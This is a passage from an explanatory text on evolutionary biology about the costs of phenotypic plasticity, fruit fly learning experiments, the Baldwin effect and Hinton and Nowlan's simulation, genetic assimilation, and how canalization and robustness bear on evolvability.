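where *w* is a genotype's fitness in that environment, *z* is its trait there, and *p* is its plasticity, measured as the difference between its traits in the two environments. The constant *a* is a baseline, β is the effect of the trait on fitness, and *C* is the effect of plasticity. A negative *C* means that plasticity has a cost. With predators, for example, the always-long and plastic fleas have the same *z*, but their *p* is 0 and 600. The plastic flea leaves 0.5 fewer offspring, so *C* is −0.5/600 offspring per micrometer of plasticity.

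This separation often fails because *z* and *p* tend to vary together. Suppose every genotype grew a spine of 200 micrometers without predators and of 400 to 800 with them. Then *p* would always equal *z* − 200, and no regression could separate the spine's effect on fitness from the effect of plasticity. Real data are less extreme, but Auld and colleagues showed in simulations that a strong correlation between *z* and *p* can still bias the result.

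Differences in condition, the total resources available to an organism, can also hide a cost of plasticity. Van Noordwijk and de Jong made the same point in 1986 about trade-offs between traits such as survival and reproduction. Similarly, a family with a large income can own both a bigger house and a bigger car than its neighbors, although money spent on one is not available for the other.

In De Lisle and Rowe's first model, genotypes with more resources are more plastic and also do better in every other way. Suppose an extra unit of resources adds three offspring through growth and health, but also increases plasticity, which reduces offspring by one. The more plastic genotypes then leave two more offspring, so the regression shows a benefit of plasticity. It would show a cost only if the added plasticity reduced offspring by more than the extra resources increased them, which De Lisle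 and Rowe consider unlikely.

Their second model does not include a separate effect of resources on fitness. A plant may grow larger leaves in rich soil just because it has more resources, and the experimenter records this as plasticity. If this kind of plasticity does not reduce fitness, including it lowers the estimated fitness loss from the kind that does.

The choice of fitness measure adds to the uncertainty. *Spatial and temporal heterogeneity alter the cost of plasticity in Pristionchus pacificus*, a study of a nematode, points out that the number of offspring in a given period has no simple relation to the cost that evolutionary theory describes. For traits that develop by trial and error, the measured cost also depends on when researchers measure performance, since a learner does worse than a specialist early in life but may catch up later.

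### The missing costs

*The fitness costs of developmental canalization and plasticity* (Van Buskirk and Steiner, 2009) combined 27 studies of 16 plant and 7 animal species that had measured selection on plasticity separately from selection on the trait. More plastic genotypes were fitter in 262 of the 536 tests, less fit in 262, and equally fit in 12, so costs of plasticity were no more common than costs of being fixed. Most costs of either kind were mild.

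Murren and colleagues note that chance would produce an even split between positive and negative results. The only departure from chance is that about 20% of results were significant in each direction, compared with an expected rate of about 2.5%. They suggest that this excess may come from unpublished null results, false positives in small samples, and repeated tests on traits that share genes.

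The simplest explanation is that costs of plasticity are rare or very small. In *Daphnia*, Latta and colleagues compared more than 900 genes in genotypes with narrow and broad salt tolerance, and found no difference in the amount of transcription, protein length or energy use. Maughan and colleagues tested for costs more directly in *Bacillus subtilis*, a bacterium that forms dormant spores when food runs short. They grew five populations for 6,000 generations without selection for making spores, and all five lost the ability. From the measured mutation rate, they calculated how fast the ability would disappear through mutation alone if it had no cost. They detected no cost in four populations, and in the fifth the loss could have spread along with a useful mutation elsewhere in the genome.

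Murren and colleagues concede that microbes suited to such long experiments may be the organisms least likely to have large costs of plasticity. In a yeast experiment, however, many mutations that damaged growth-control signaling were beneficial in a constant environment. This could mean that sensing itself is costly, or only that the traits it controlled were costly.

The most recent test also found no cost of plasticity. In *Phenotypic Plasticity in Arabidopsis thaliana Is Fitness‐Neutral*, Shamsid‐Deen and Whitney (2026) grew 1,008 thale cress plants from 21 wild lineages with and without competitors, fertilizer and caterpillars. More plastic lineages produced neither more nor fewer seeds. But 21 lineages is a small sample for detecting a mild cost, and the design does not rule out the problem of unequal condition.

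Another possibility is that selection has already removed the costs. Maherali, Caruso and colleagues (2010) argue in *Adaptive Value and Costs of Physiological Plasticity to Soil Moisture Limitation* that strong selection should eliminate costly genotypes from natural populations, so researchers who sample wild plants would not find them. Crosses between populations may recover such genotypes, so the team tested crossed lines of a wild oat. A working group at NESCent, the US National Evolutionary Synthesis Center, also asked whether selection for plasticity would reduce its costs.

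Yeast shows how this can happen. An ancestral yeast gene both detected the sugar galactose and helped digest it, so the cell had to make some of the protein even without galactose. After the gene was duplicated, one copy specialized in detection and the other in digestion, and the cell could make the digestive enzyme mainly when it was useful. Murren and colleagues class this benefit as a reduced cost of phenotype, but the same process could reduce a cost of plasticity.

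The costs of plasticity may also appear mainly under stress. Van Buskirk and Steiner found them more pronounced in stressful conditions, and De Lisle and Rowe's second model can produce this pattern. An organism with plenty of food can maintain its sensors without having fewer offspring.

If costs are usually small, something else must keep plasticity from becoming universal. Murren and colleagues propose relaxed selection. Suppose a beetle has one set of digestive enzymes for willow and another for birch, and switching between them has no fitness cost. Selection removes harmful mutations in the birch enzymes only in years when the beetles eat birch, while a birch specialist's enzymes face selection every year. Over generations, the switching beetles become worse at digesting each tree than beetles that specialize on it. *Toward a population genetic framework of developmental evolution* (2010)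 sets out this argument in detail. Consistent with it, genes that are active in only one of several body forms have diverged more between species in social insects and beetles.

### Fruit flies that evolved to learn

Murren and colleagues expect most regulatory machinery to have low costs, but they make an exception for large brains and for learning, where an animal has to try several behaviors and spends time and energy on the bad ones. They add that the cost of the trait and the cost of plasticity are hard to separate in learning, because trying behaviors is a cost of both kinds.

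Frederic Mery and Tadeusz Kawecki avoided the regression problem by breeding good learners from ordinary flies and then looking for what the flies had lost. Their 2002 experiment started with 2,000 flies caught in Basel and kept eight selected and eight control populations, each with 150 adults per generation. The selected flies spent three hours with orange and pineapple jelly, one of which contained bitter quinine. Only eggs laid three to six hours later, on the fruit that had not contained quinine, founded the next generation.

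The fruit paired with quinine was orange in one generation and pineapple in the next, so an inherited preference for either did not help. The control flies never encountered quinine, so they had nothing to learn. A fly could also gain by laying more eggs overall, so learning would spread only if it did not reduce egg-laying too much.

The experiment ran for 51 generations, and most of the improvement came in the first 20. The selected flies' preference without training did not change. They changed their choice after one 45-minute exposure to quinine, while control flies needed 135 minutes for pineapple and 225 for orange. After 315 minutes, both groups avoided the fruit equally. The selected flies also remembered for at least three hours, while the controls had no detectable memory after two. The selected flies also learned better with apple and tomato, which were new to both groups. Mery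 estimates that by generation 23, better learning gave a fly a 15% advantage in long-run (geometric mean) fitness under these conditions.

Mery tested larvae to see whether a greater ability to learn lowers a fly's fitness whether or not it ever learns. He placed ten eggs from a selected or control line in a vial with ten eggs from a white-eyed laboratory strain, supplied either ample yeast (125 milligrams) or less (50 or 25 milligrams), and counted the survivors of each eye color. With ample food, the selected and control larvae did equally well. The selected larvae competed significantly worse at both 50 milligrams (p = 0.0036) and 25 milligrams (p = 0.012). Mery's test statistics imply that selection history accounts for about two thirds of the variation among the ten lines at 50 milligrams and 57% at 25 milligrams.

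Inbreeding could have produced the same result if it had been worse in the selected lines. Mery crossed the lines within each group, which should restore lost vigor, but the difference remained. Harmful genes that happened to lie close to the learning genes could also explain the result, but Mery thinks this unlikely because the starting population was large and had mixed for about 14 generations.

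The selection experiment did not expose this cost because the experimenters raised the larvae at low density on plentiful food. The 15% advantage therefore leaves out the larvae's losses in crowded, half-eaten fruit, where many wild flies grow up. The result also fits the idea that costs appear under stress, since tests with ample food alone would have found no cost.

Mery and Kawecki (2004), in *An operating cost of learning in Drosophila melanogaster*, then tested whether using the ability to learn had a cost. After 57 generations, they took flies from five selected and five control lines and trained them with quinine every day for 24 days, to avoid pineapple one day and orange the next. Other flies from the same lines received the same treatment without quinine. Overnight, all the flies had only plain jelly with a little yeast, which kept them mildly short of food.

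About 70% of the flies survived in every group. Training did not change how many eggs the control lines laid. In the selected lines, trained flies laid progressively fewer eggs than their untrained relatives from about the twelfth day. Untrained flies from the selected and control lines laid similar numbers, so the loss appeared only with training.

Only two of the five selected lines showed a clear decline, and one showed none. Mery and Kawecki report a highly significant difference between selected and control lines, but they tested it against the day-to-day scatter. The lines are what evolved separately, and comparing the difference with the variation among them gives a ratio of only about 3.1, below the usual significance threshold of 5.3. The operating cost is therefore less firmly established than the larval one.

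A comparison among the selected lines also supports this. Late in the experiment, the lines that still learned well had lost the most egg production. The correlation was −0.96 in days 13 to 18 and −0.93 in days 19 to 24, although each figure is based on only five lines.

Mery and Kawecki consider three explanations for the drop in egg-laying. The selected flies might have become more sensitive to quinine, but that wouldn't explain why they also learned better with sugar as a reward. Old and new memories might have interfered with each other, so that flies came to regard both fruits as bad and held back their eggs. This could explain why learning declined in the second half, but then the lines whose learning declined more should also have lost more eggs, and they tended to lose fewer. Learning might also have used energy that would otherwise have gone to eggs. This fits the pattern across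 lines, but nobody measured where the energy went.

Both costs count against learners in the break-even calculation, along with their early mistakes. An operating cost grows each time conditions change and the animal has to learn again. Mery suggests that very frequent change within a lifetime could therefore select against learning. But in another of his experiments, learning improved even when the same fruit was best in every generation, so such costs do not always stop it from spreading.

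## How learning alters what is inherited

In Mery and Kawecki's experiment where the same fruit was best in every generation, the flies' unlearned preference also evolved, and the opportunity to learn affected how much it changed. The flies' offspring did not inherit what their parents had learned, but learning affects which animals reproduce, and so which genes spread. Biologists have argued since the 1890s about whether this speeds up genetic change or slows it down.

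### Three ideas that look alike

Suppose the willows in the beetles' valley become permanently toxic. Beetles that can learn switch to birch, and thousands of generations later their descendants hatch preferring it. Three ideas may help explain this.

One way learning could alter what is inherited is through the inheritance of acquired traits, an idea usually associated with Lamarck. If a beetle learned to prefer birch, the experience would alter its eggs, and its offspring would hatch with the same preference. Belew (1990), in *Evolution, Learning, and Culture*, writes that there is almost no evidence for the mechanism this would need. Hinton and Nowlan (1987), in *How Learning Can Guide Evolution*, add that the computation would generally be very hard, because the animal would have to work backward through learning and development to find the genes that produce the learned habit.

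In the Baldwin effect, named after the psychologist James Mark Baldwin, learning influences which inherited variants selection favors. All the learning beetles can survive on birch, but those born with a slight taste for it make fewer mistakes and leave more offspring, so the genes for that taste spread. The philosopher David Papineau explains that Baldwin and his contemporaries already accepted that learning cannot rewrite genes. They were looking for a Darwinian process that could produce a similar result.

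In genetic assimilation, an inherited trait replaces a learned or environmentally induced one. This is one possible outcome of the Baldwin effect. Frozen Evolution's *Learned behavior may accelerate the adaptive evolution due to the Baldwin effect* notes that people often confuse the two. Papineau speaks of a Baldwin effect only if the trait becomes innate throughout the population. Under the broader definition used here, learning can also have a Baldwin effect by protecting a poor inherited preference from selection, and assimilation may then never happen.

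Genetic assimilation doesn't require learning. In the early 1950s the biologist Conrad Waddington heated fruit fly pupae to 40°C for four hours, and some of the adults lacked a small vein that normally crosses the wing. He bred from these flies and repeated the procedure with each generation. The trait became more common among heated flies, and after about 14 generations a few flies lacked the vein without any heating. By breeding from those, he obtained lines in which most flies lacked it under ordinary conditions.

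Waddington also bred from the heated flies that kept the vein, and in that line the response to heat became rarer. The original flies must therefore have differed genetically in how easily heat disrupted the vein. Selection for vein loss brought together the variants that made disruption easy, until it happened without heat. The experiment shows that assimilation can happen, but Waddington chose the parents himself, and nothing suggests that losing the vein helped the flies.

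### Hinton and Nowlan's simulation

To find out how much difference learning could make to evolution, Hinton and Nowlan simulated a problem that selection alone can hardly solve. Each organism has a small neural network with 20 possible connections, and gains an advantage only if all 20 are set correctly.

1. Each of 1,000 organisms has 20 genes, one per connection. A gene has one of three alleles (variants): 1 for a correct setting, 0 for an incorrect one, and ? for a connection left to learning. At the start, 25% of alleles are 1, 25% are 0 and 50% are ?.
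2. Each organism sets its undecided connections at random, up to 1,000 times. If it hits on the correct network, it recognizes this and stops.
3. The organism's fitness depends on how many trials it used. Harvey (1993), in *The Puzzle of the Persistent Question Marks*, gives the formula as F = 1 + 19(1000 − i)/1000, where *i* is the number of trials. An organism born with the correct network has a fitness of 20, and one that never finds it has a fitness of 1.
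4. Organisms reproduce in proportion to fitness, and each offspring combines genes from two parents. A parent passes on its ? alleles as ?, whatever settings it learned.

Without the ? allele, there are 2²⁰, or about a million, possible genotypes. One has a fitness of 20 and all the others have a fitness of 1, including those with 19 correct genes, so selection cannot favor any genotype until the perfect one appears. Even then, mating with almost any other organism would break it up. Hinton and Nowlan calculate that, without learning, a perfect organism would leave on average less than one perfect offspring.

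With learning, an organism can succeed even if some of its alleles are undecided, as long as none are wrong. Harvey calculates the expected fitness of such an organism from its number of undecided alleles.

| Undecided alleles | Expected fitness |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20 |
| 5 | 19.4 |
| 8 | 15.2 |
| 10 | 7.9 |
| 12 | 3.1 |
| 14 | 1.6 |
| 20 | 1.01 |

Learning turns the isolated fitness peak into a slope. An organism with ten undecided alleles is on average two and a half times as fit as one with twelve, so selection can favor each additional correct allele long before all 20 are in place. The commentary *Cooperation as well as learning* (2024) describes learning as giving value to a partial set of genes that would otherwise be useless.

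The population still needs some luck to reach the slope. Only about three organisms in the first thousand have no wrong allele (0.75²⁰ × 1,000 ≈ 3.2). Belew estimated that about two organisms in the first generation would find the correct network, but he assumed that each had ten undecided alleles. Organisms without a wrong allele have about 13 undecided alleles on average, which lowers the expected number to about 0.6. In Harvey's version, organisms with very high fitness typically appeared between generations 5 and 15, and the wrong alleles (0s) then quickly disappeared.

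Learning reduces the number of organisms this simulation needs, but not the number of guesses. A thousand organisms with a thousand trials each can make a million guesses in one generation, about as many as there are possible networks. Hinton and Nowlan argue that a learning trial takes far less time and energy than producing a new organism but can help the search almost as much. If a trial took as much time and energy as producing an offspring, most of the advantage would disappear. Santos, Szathmáry and Fontanari (2015), in *Phenotypic plasticity, the Baldwin effect, and the speeding up of evolution*, go further and call the speed-up an illusion with computational roots.

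Hinton and Nowlan acknowledge that their simulation is unrealistic in other ways. Real genes do not each control one connection, and organisms need some way to recognize success before learning can help them. However, the simulated organisms learn by random guessing, which is about the weakest form of learning possible because earlier guesses don't affect later ones.

### Why undecided alleles persist

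The simulated organisms' connections never all become innate. In Hinton and Nowlan's published graph, the share of ? alleles seems to level off at about 45%. They explained that selection hardly favors fixing the last few connections, because an organism can learn a few settings in a handful of trials. The table above is consistent with this, since five undecided alleles reduce fitness only from 20 to 19.4.

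Harvey reran the model 20 times for 500 generations, and between 6% and 20% of alleles were still undecided at the end, although Belew had thought they would eventually disappear. In 19 of the 20 runs, at least one gene had the ? allele in every organism. Without mutation, such a gene can never change again.

Harvey gives two reasons why ? alleles persist. The first successful organism has so many descendants that within about ten generations at least half of the gene pool typically comes from it, including any ? alleles it carried. After that, fitness differences are so small that genetic drift, the random variation in which organisms leave offspring, largely decides what happens to each gene. Some genes end up as 1 in every organism and others as ?.

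An organism with no undecided alleles is only 0.19% fitter than one with a single undecided allele. Even without drift, the correct allele would need about 4,800 generations at that advantage to replace the last undecided one, spreading from 1% of the population to 99%.

Selection on individuals also doesn't optimize the amount of learning in Hinton and Nowlan's model, according to *The revival of the Baldwin Effect* (2017), which followed a very large number of runs until every population was uniform.

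### When learning slows evolution

Ancel (2000), in *Undermining the Baldwin expediting effect*, objected that the models in which plasticity speeds up evolution all assume the extreme case in which one phenotype has high fitness and all others are equally bad. In a model of continuously varying traits, Ancel found that plasticity can slow adaptation. If moderately good inherited traits already improve fitness, selection can favor them without learning, and learning can reduce the fitness differences that selection acts on.

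Morgan, Suchow and Griffiths (2020) report support for the idea that plasticity makes useful traits appear sooner. But theory suggests that it also delays the point at which genes for those traits become fixed in the population, because once animals can reliably learn a trait, being born with it brings little extra advantage.

This is known as the hiding effect, because learning hides inherited differences from selection. Paenke, Kawecki and Sendhoff (2009), in *The Influence of Learning on Evolution*, worked out when it occurs. They define a gain function

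g(x) = f_l(x) / f(x)

where *x* is the inherited value of a trait, f(x) is the fitness of an individual with that value if it cannot learn, and f_l(x) is its fitness if it can. If the gain is larger for individuals that would be fitter anyway, learning speeds up evolution. If it is larger for those that would be less fit, learning slows evolution down. If the gain is the same for everyone, learning has no effect on the speed.

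For example, suppose half of a beetle population hatches with a weak preference for the safe tree and half with a strong one. The offspring numbers below are invented.

| What learning does | Offspring (weak / strong) | Gain (weak / strong) | Strong preference in next generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | 2 / 4 | – | 67% |
| Adds two offspring to each | 4 / 6 | 2 / 1.5 | 60% |
| Doubles both | 4 / 8 | 2 / 2 | 67% |
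| Adds one to weak, four to strong | 3 / 8 | 1.5 / 2 | 73% |

In the second row, learning gives both kinds of beetle the same number of extra offspring, which slows the spread of the strong preference. Selection depends on relative fitness, and an equal gain shrinks the ratio between their offspring numbers.

Paenke and colleagues apply the formula to a model by Daniel Papaj in which insects must adapt to a single host plant. An insect hatches with a response between 0 and 1, where 1 is best, and learning moves it steadily toward 1. With their illustrative settings, an insect hatched at 0.8 would be about 2.7 times as fit as one hatched at 0.2 if neither could learn. When both learn, its advantage is only 1.7%, because the insect hatched at 0.2 has caught up for most of its life, so selection on the inherited response almost vanishes.

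Hinton and Nowlan's model has the opposite pattern. Learning hardly helps an organism with 14 undecided alleles, but it can raise fitness from 1 to about 19 in an organism with only five. The gain increases toward the peak, so the formula predicts that learning speeds up evolution, as happened in the simulation.

The gain function applies while a population is climbing a single slope. It doesn't predict how long a population takes to cross a valley between two peaks. Borenstein and colleagues studied that case and found that learning can shorten the average time to reach the highest peak, because it makes the valleys shallower.

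### Fruit flies with and without a chance to learn

Mery and Kawecki tested both predictions in fruit flies. In *The Effect of Learning on Experimental Evolution of Resource Preference in Drosophila* (2004), they bred flies only from eggs laid on one fruit, always orange in some lines and always pineapple in others. Half the lines for each fruit received the quinine training of the 2002 experiment, always with the quinine in the other fruit. The remaining lines never encountered quinine, so selection could act only on their unlearned preference. After 23 generations, Mery and Kawecki measured where flies laid their eggs without training.

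| Fruit that selection favored | Eggs on that fruit at the start | After 23 generations without learning | After 23 generations with learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pineapple | 42% | 48% | 55% |
| Orange | 58% | 72% | 66% |

Allowing learning more than doubled the shift toward pineapple and reduced the shift toward orange by almost half. The effect of learning differed significantly between the two directions at generation 23 (p = 0.004) and generation 46 (p = 0.017). The comparisons within each fruit are weaker. For pineapple, the effect of learning was significant at generation 23 (p = 0.024) but not at generation 46 (p = 0.20), after an accidental insecticide poisoning had killed 14 of the 39 lines. Even so, all four surviving pineapple lines with learning laid a larger share of their eggs on pineapple than any line without it.

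Learning ability also improved in the lines that could use it, contrary to the absolute fixity argument, which assumes that the inherited response is already right. In Papaj's model, selection favors learning until the inherited preference reaches the best one, and the flies' inherited preference was still far from it after nearly 50 generations.

Paenke and colleagues suggest that one gain function could explain both directions. Learning may help most when a fly has no strong preference either way, because a fly that strongly prefers the wrong fruit rarely samples the right one, and a fly that already prefers the right fruit has little left to learn. The pineapple lines started at 42%, where the gain from learning would still be rising, and the orange lines at 58%, where it would be falling. A simulation with a gain function of this shape reproduced the pattern. However, they chose the function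 to fit the fly data and adjusted its width to make it steep where evolution started, so the simulation shows only that the explanation can work.

A harder problem is that the pineapple lines had almost no detectable response to the training they evolved under. Flies from these lines that were trained to avoid orange laid as many eggs on it three to six hours later as untrained flies did. If the flies weren't learning to avoid orange, it is hard to see how learning could have sped up their evolution. Mery and Kawecki suggest that a few flies may have responded, too few to detect but enough to affect selection, or that the response was stronger early in the experiment.

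Mery and Kawecki also propose an explanation that doesn't involve the gain function. Female fruit flies like to lay eggs where other females have laid theirs. A fly with a rare inherited taste for pineapple might still follow the crowd to orange, so selection wouldn't act on her preference. If training moved the crowd toward pineapple, she could act on that preference. Mery and Kawecki doubt that the initial preference for orange, at 58%, was strong enough for this to matter much. The experiment shows that learning's effect on evolution can vary in direction and size within a single species, but the reason is still unknown.

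### Changing environments and learning from others

Hinton and Nowlan's target never moves, so undecided alleles are useful only until the population finds it. Le (2026), in *The forces at hand*, extended their model with a moving target and learning from others. In each generation, with probability ψ, the correct setting of one randomly chosen connection reverses. Learners can also observe successful members of the previous generation, which raises the probability *p* of guessing a connection correctly above one half.

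Le calculates how expected fitness changes if an organism with *q* undecided alleles, and no wrong ones, leaves one more connection undecided:

Δ(q) = (ψ/L) × [F(q + 1) − 1] − [1 − ψ(L − q)/L] × C(q)

Here *L* is the number of connections (20), F(q) is the expected fitness of an organism with *q* settings to learn, and C(q) = F(q) − F(q + 1) is the fitness lost by having one more to learn. The first term is the benefit of leaving one more connection undecided. With probability ψ/L, the target changes at that connection, and the organism can still learn the new setting, while the fitness of an organism with a fixed gene there falls to 1. The second term is the fitness lost because learning is slower.

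When ψ = 0, plasticity has no benefit, so it can only be neutral or harmful, however much the organisms learn from each other. Suppose instead that ψ = 0.05 and an organism has five undecided alleles. If the organism guesses at random, a sixth undecided allele has a benefit of 0.044 and a penalty of 0.585, so selection acts against that allele. If watching others raises *p* to 0.9, the benefit is 0.047 and the penalty is only 0.003, so selection favors it.

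Le concludes that environmental change is the only source of benefit from plasticity, and that learning from others only lowers the cost of plasticity. This is slightly too strong, because learning from others also raises the benefit a little through F, which appears in the benefit term. But this increase is very small in the example, and social learning cannot create a benefit when the environment never changes.

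The simulations match the formula's main result, with selection acting against plasticity in all 132 runs in a constant environment. But in one set of runs that began with 80% undecided alleles, the share was still 80% after 400 generations with strong social learning, compared with 14% without it. Social learning had reduced the fitness disadvantage of undecided alleles so much that selection barely removed them. Belew and others had taken a high final share of undecided alleles as a sign that selection favored learning, but Le's result undermines that inference.

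When the target moved, populations without social learning usually ended up with no organisms that could reach it. Even at one change per 200 generations, only a quarter of them still had any. With social learning at full strength, selection favored plasticity in all 12 runs once ψ reached 0.05. In a separate test with a constant target, however, full reliance on others lowered average fitness from 19.8 to 16.8. This is a stronger version of Rogers's result that copying need not make a population better off.

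These results come from one minimal model with a single correct answer and no partial credit. Le did not vary the number of connections or learning trials, and the model's genes cannot mutate, so a population that loses the target can never recover. Le also notes that the result may not hold where partly correct behavior has some value, as it usually does for animals.

### How often does assimilation happen in nature?

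Conditions in Waddington's fly experiments and Hinton and Nowlan's simulation were unusually favorable for assimilation because selection was stronger and more consistent than it usually is in nature. Waddington allowed only flies with the trait to breed, and Hinton and Nowlan made an organism with the right network up to 20 times as fit as its rivals.

Scheiner, Barfield and Holt (2017) modeled how populations respond to environmental change when plasticity itself can evolve. According to Le's summary, they found that genetic assimilation as originally proposed is too slow to be likely, and that plasticity can rescue populations from extinction when the environment changes. A plastic population can therefore survive in new conditions even if the traits its members develop or learn never become genetically fixed.

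The missing costs of plasticity support the same conclusion. An inherited trait can replace a learned one only if being born with the trait is better than learning it. If plasticity does little harm to fitness and learning is quick, selection has hardly any difference to act on. Assimilation should then be most likely where learning is slow, demanding or dangerous, as it is for a beetle that can die the first time it eats the wrong leaf.

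Field evidence is hard to obtain. Biologists who find an innate behavior today usually can't tell whether the species' ancestors learned it, and direct measurements of selection on plasticity in nature are rare. Critics of the idea that plasticity leads evolution argue that selection on genetic variation still determines the direction of change, even if a learned or induced trait comes first.

Hinton and Nowlan left the importance of the Baldwin effect open. They wrote that the effect is of little interest if natural selection usually has a gradual slope to climb, but learning could be an important way to reach useful combinations of genes if those are often isolated peaks. Nobody knows how common such peaks are, and Hinton and Nowlan doubted that simple simulations could settle the question.

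## Robustness and the capacity to evolve

Before Waddington heated his fruit flies, all of them had the wing vein, although they differed genetically in how easily heat disrupted it. Their development produced the same wing from different genes, a buffering that Waddington called canalization. *Genetic Assimilation of an Acquired Character* (Waddington, 1953) described it as a tendency, shaped by natural selection, for development to produce normal organs despite slight abnormalities in the genotype or the environment. Waddington's textbook (1956) gives the example of fly tissue that can become either a leg or a wing but is very hard to turn into something in between. After a mild disturbance, the tissue tends to return to its usual path.

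### Buffering against mutation and against the environment

Waddington's definition of canalization covers both environmental and genetic disturbances. A beetle that grows normal wings in both cold and warm springs shows environmental canalization, and one that grows normal wings despite a mutation in a wing gene shows genetic canalization. A trait can have either kind without the other.

Natural selection easily explains environmental canalization, but *Why and how genetic canalization evolves in gene regulatory networks* calls the evolution of lower sensitivity to mutation less straightforward. Buffering against weather is useful to beetles in every generation because they all encounter it, but buffering against new mutations that affect their wings helps only the few that carry one.

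Selection can still favor genetic canalization directly if the population is large and mutates often enough. Bloom, Lu and colleagues (2007), in *Evolution favors protein mutational robustness in sufficiently large populations*, evolved proteins in the laboratory under the same selection and mutation rate but in populations of different sizes. Proteins from the larger population tended to tolerate mutations better.

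Genetic canalization could also be a by-product of something else. In *Waddington's canalization revisited*, Siegal and Bergman (2002) tested this with a simulated network of ten genes that switch each other on and off.

1. An organism's genotype is a table of numbers *w*, in which w_ij is the effect of gene *j* on gene *i*. Some of the numbers are zero, meaning no effect.
2. Development starts from a fixed pattern of gene activity and updates it repeatedly by s_i(t + 1) = f(Σ_j w_ij s_j(t)), where s_i is the activity of gene *i* and *f* keeps the result between −1 and 1.
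3. If the pattern settles within 100 updates, the settled pattern is the phenotype. Otherwise the organism dies.
4. A population of 500 organisms mates and mutates for 400 generations. In some runs, organisms closer to a particular pattern are also more likely to survive.

Siegal and Bergman then changed one number in each organism's table and measured how far the settled pattern moved. Sensitivity to mutation fell quickly when selection strongly favored one pattern, and about as quickly when that selection was weaker. It also fell when any stable pattern was equally good, and even when each pair of parents could keep trying until one of their offspring developed successfully, so that failed offspring did not put the pair at a disadvantage.

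Networks with more connections became less sensitive to mutations. In networks where about 75% of possible connections were present, the share of mutations that left development stable rose from 73% to 95%. Siegal and Bergman concluded that canalization may be an inevitable consequence of complex development and may not require selection to suppress variation.

They concede that it is hard to imagine a species in nature that needs stable development but does equally well whatever form results. They reply that the need for stability acts alongside selection for a particular trait, and may act faster. The model also simplifies mutation by having it replace the strength of an existing connection with an unrelated number and never add a connection.

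### Hidden variation

Canalization seems to conflict with evolvability, a lineage's capacity to produce heritable variation that selection can use. If most mutations leave a trait unchanged, members of a population differ little in that trait, and selection has little to act on.

The usual argument that robustness can help evolution is that selection does not remove mutations with no visible effect, so they accumulate. A later change in the environment or in other genes can expose them all at once. In Waddington's experiment, for example, heat initially disrupted a wing vein in about a third of the flies. In the line he bred for vein loss, that share rose to about 97% in 20 generations. In the line he bred against it, the share fell below 7% in 16 generations, although it later rose again for reasons he could not explain.

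Waddington's crosses traced the trait to many genes on at least two chromosomes. He suggested that the genes' effects add up, and that the original flies never carried enough of these genes to cross the threshold for losing the vein at normal temperatures. He thought it unlikely that heat had caused new mutations, because so many genes were involved and the flies responded to selection immediately.

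Suzanne Rutherford and Susan Lindquist exposed hidden variation in flies by impairing Hsp90, a protein that stabilizes many other proteins. They described Hsp90 as an evolutionary "capacitor" that stores variation until conditions become extreme. Siegal and Bergman warn against inferring that Hsp90 exists to store variation, since the storage may be a side effect of its role in development.

### A small neutral network

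A neutral network is a set of genotypes that produce the same phenotype and are connected by single mutations. Suppose four genetic switches control a beetle's color, and each mutation flips one switch. A beetle is green whenever switches 1 and 2 are off. Switches 3 and 4 don't affect a green beetle's color, but they affect which color results if a mutation turns on switch 1 or 2.

| Switches 3 and 4 in a green beetle | Color if switch 1 turns on | Color if switch 2 turns on |
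|---|---|---|
| Both off | Brown | Black |
| Only 4 on | Brown | Red |
| Both on | Yellow | Red |
| Only 3 on | Blue | Black |

Of a green beetle's four possible single mutations, two leave it green and the other two produce different colors. Suppose that white beetles need all four switches on, and that flipping each one produces a different new color. A white beetle is then one mutation away from four other colors, and a green beetle from only two. But a green population that contains all four green genotypes is one mutation away from five other colors, one more than the white population.

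If a hot summer had the same effect on development as turning on switch 1, the green beetles' offspring would hatch brown, yellow or blue, and selection could act on inherited differences that were invisible the year before.

Wagner (2008), in *Robustness and evolvability*, found the same contrast in RNA, a molecule whose chain of chemical letters folds into a shape. The sequence of letters is the genotype and the shape is the phenotype. A sequence of 30 letters has 90 neighbors that differ from it in one letter. Sequences that shared their shape with more neighbors had fewer other shapes among their neighbors (a correlation of −0.64). But shapes whose sequences were more robust on average had more other shapes one letter change away from their whole neutral network (a correlation of 0.55).

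The second correlation is partly built into the method. Wagner multiplied the number of new shapes found near 100 sampled sequences by how common the original shape was, and common shapes are also more robust. His simulations of evolving populations avoid this problem. He started with 500 identical sequences and removed any mutant that lost the original shape. After ten generations, populations with a common, robust shape had 2,118 different shapes within one mutation, compared with 874 for populations with a rare one. The robust populations lost fewer mutants, so they accumulated more different sequences.

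Having more shapes within reach doesn't help much in finding one particular distant shape. When Wagner simulated random searches for a specific target, the robustness of the starting sequence made almost no difference to how long the searches took. The typical search passed through 63 shapes, so the starting point soon stopped mattering.

### When robustness speeds up adaptation

Draghi, Parsons and colleagues (2010), in *Mutational robustness can facilitate adaptation*, modeled when robustness helps a population adapt to a new environment. In their model, a mutation is neutral with probability *q*, which measures robustness. Otherwise it produces one of the *K* phenotypes, out of *P* alternatives, that are within reach of that genotype. A neutral mutation can change which *K* phenotypes are within reach.

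Suppose only one of 100 alternatives suits the new environment, and every member of the population has a genotype that can't reach it directly. A descendant needs two mutations. The first must be neutral and lead to a genotype that can reach the right phenotype, which has probability q × K/P. The second must produce that phenotype, which has probability (1 − q)/K. Multiplying the two gives

q(1 − q)/P

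With P = 100, this is zero when no mutations are neutral, 0.0009 when 10% are, 0.0025 when half are, and 0.0009 when 90% are. When robustness is too low, the population never accumulates the genotypes it needs, and when robustness is too high, those genotypes rarely produce anything new.

The full model also includes chance losses and population size, so the best *q* is not always one half. The optimum rises as *K* becomes smaller relative to *P*. If every genotype can reach every phenotype (*K* = *P*), the first step is unnecessary and robustness only slows adaptation.

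Draghi and colleagues also found that larger populations and higher mutation rates bring the result closer to the simple expectation that robustness slows adaptation. A large population with many mutations probably already contains genotypes that can reach the right phenotype. But larger populations and higher mutation rates also make it more likely that robustness increases the diversity of mutants. The effect of robustness on evolvability can therefore depend on whether evolvability means the speed of adaptation or the variety of new traits.

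For simulated RNA of 40 letters, Draghi and colleagues estimated *K* at about 19 and *P* at more than 60,000, which easily meets the condition for robustness to help. When they evolved populations of this RNA, intermediate robustness was best, as the model predicts.

Other experiments also give mixed results. In *Robustness promotes evolvability of thermotolerance in an RNA virus*, populations descended from robust viruses evolved greater heat resistance than those descended from fragile ones. *The effect of genetic robustness on evolvability in digital organisms* reports that robustness slowed the first adaptive steps of self-copying computer programs but helped them adapt in the long run. The early disadvantage was brief or absent at high mutation rates.

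### Stable traits that depend on flexible processes

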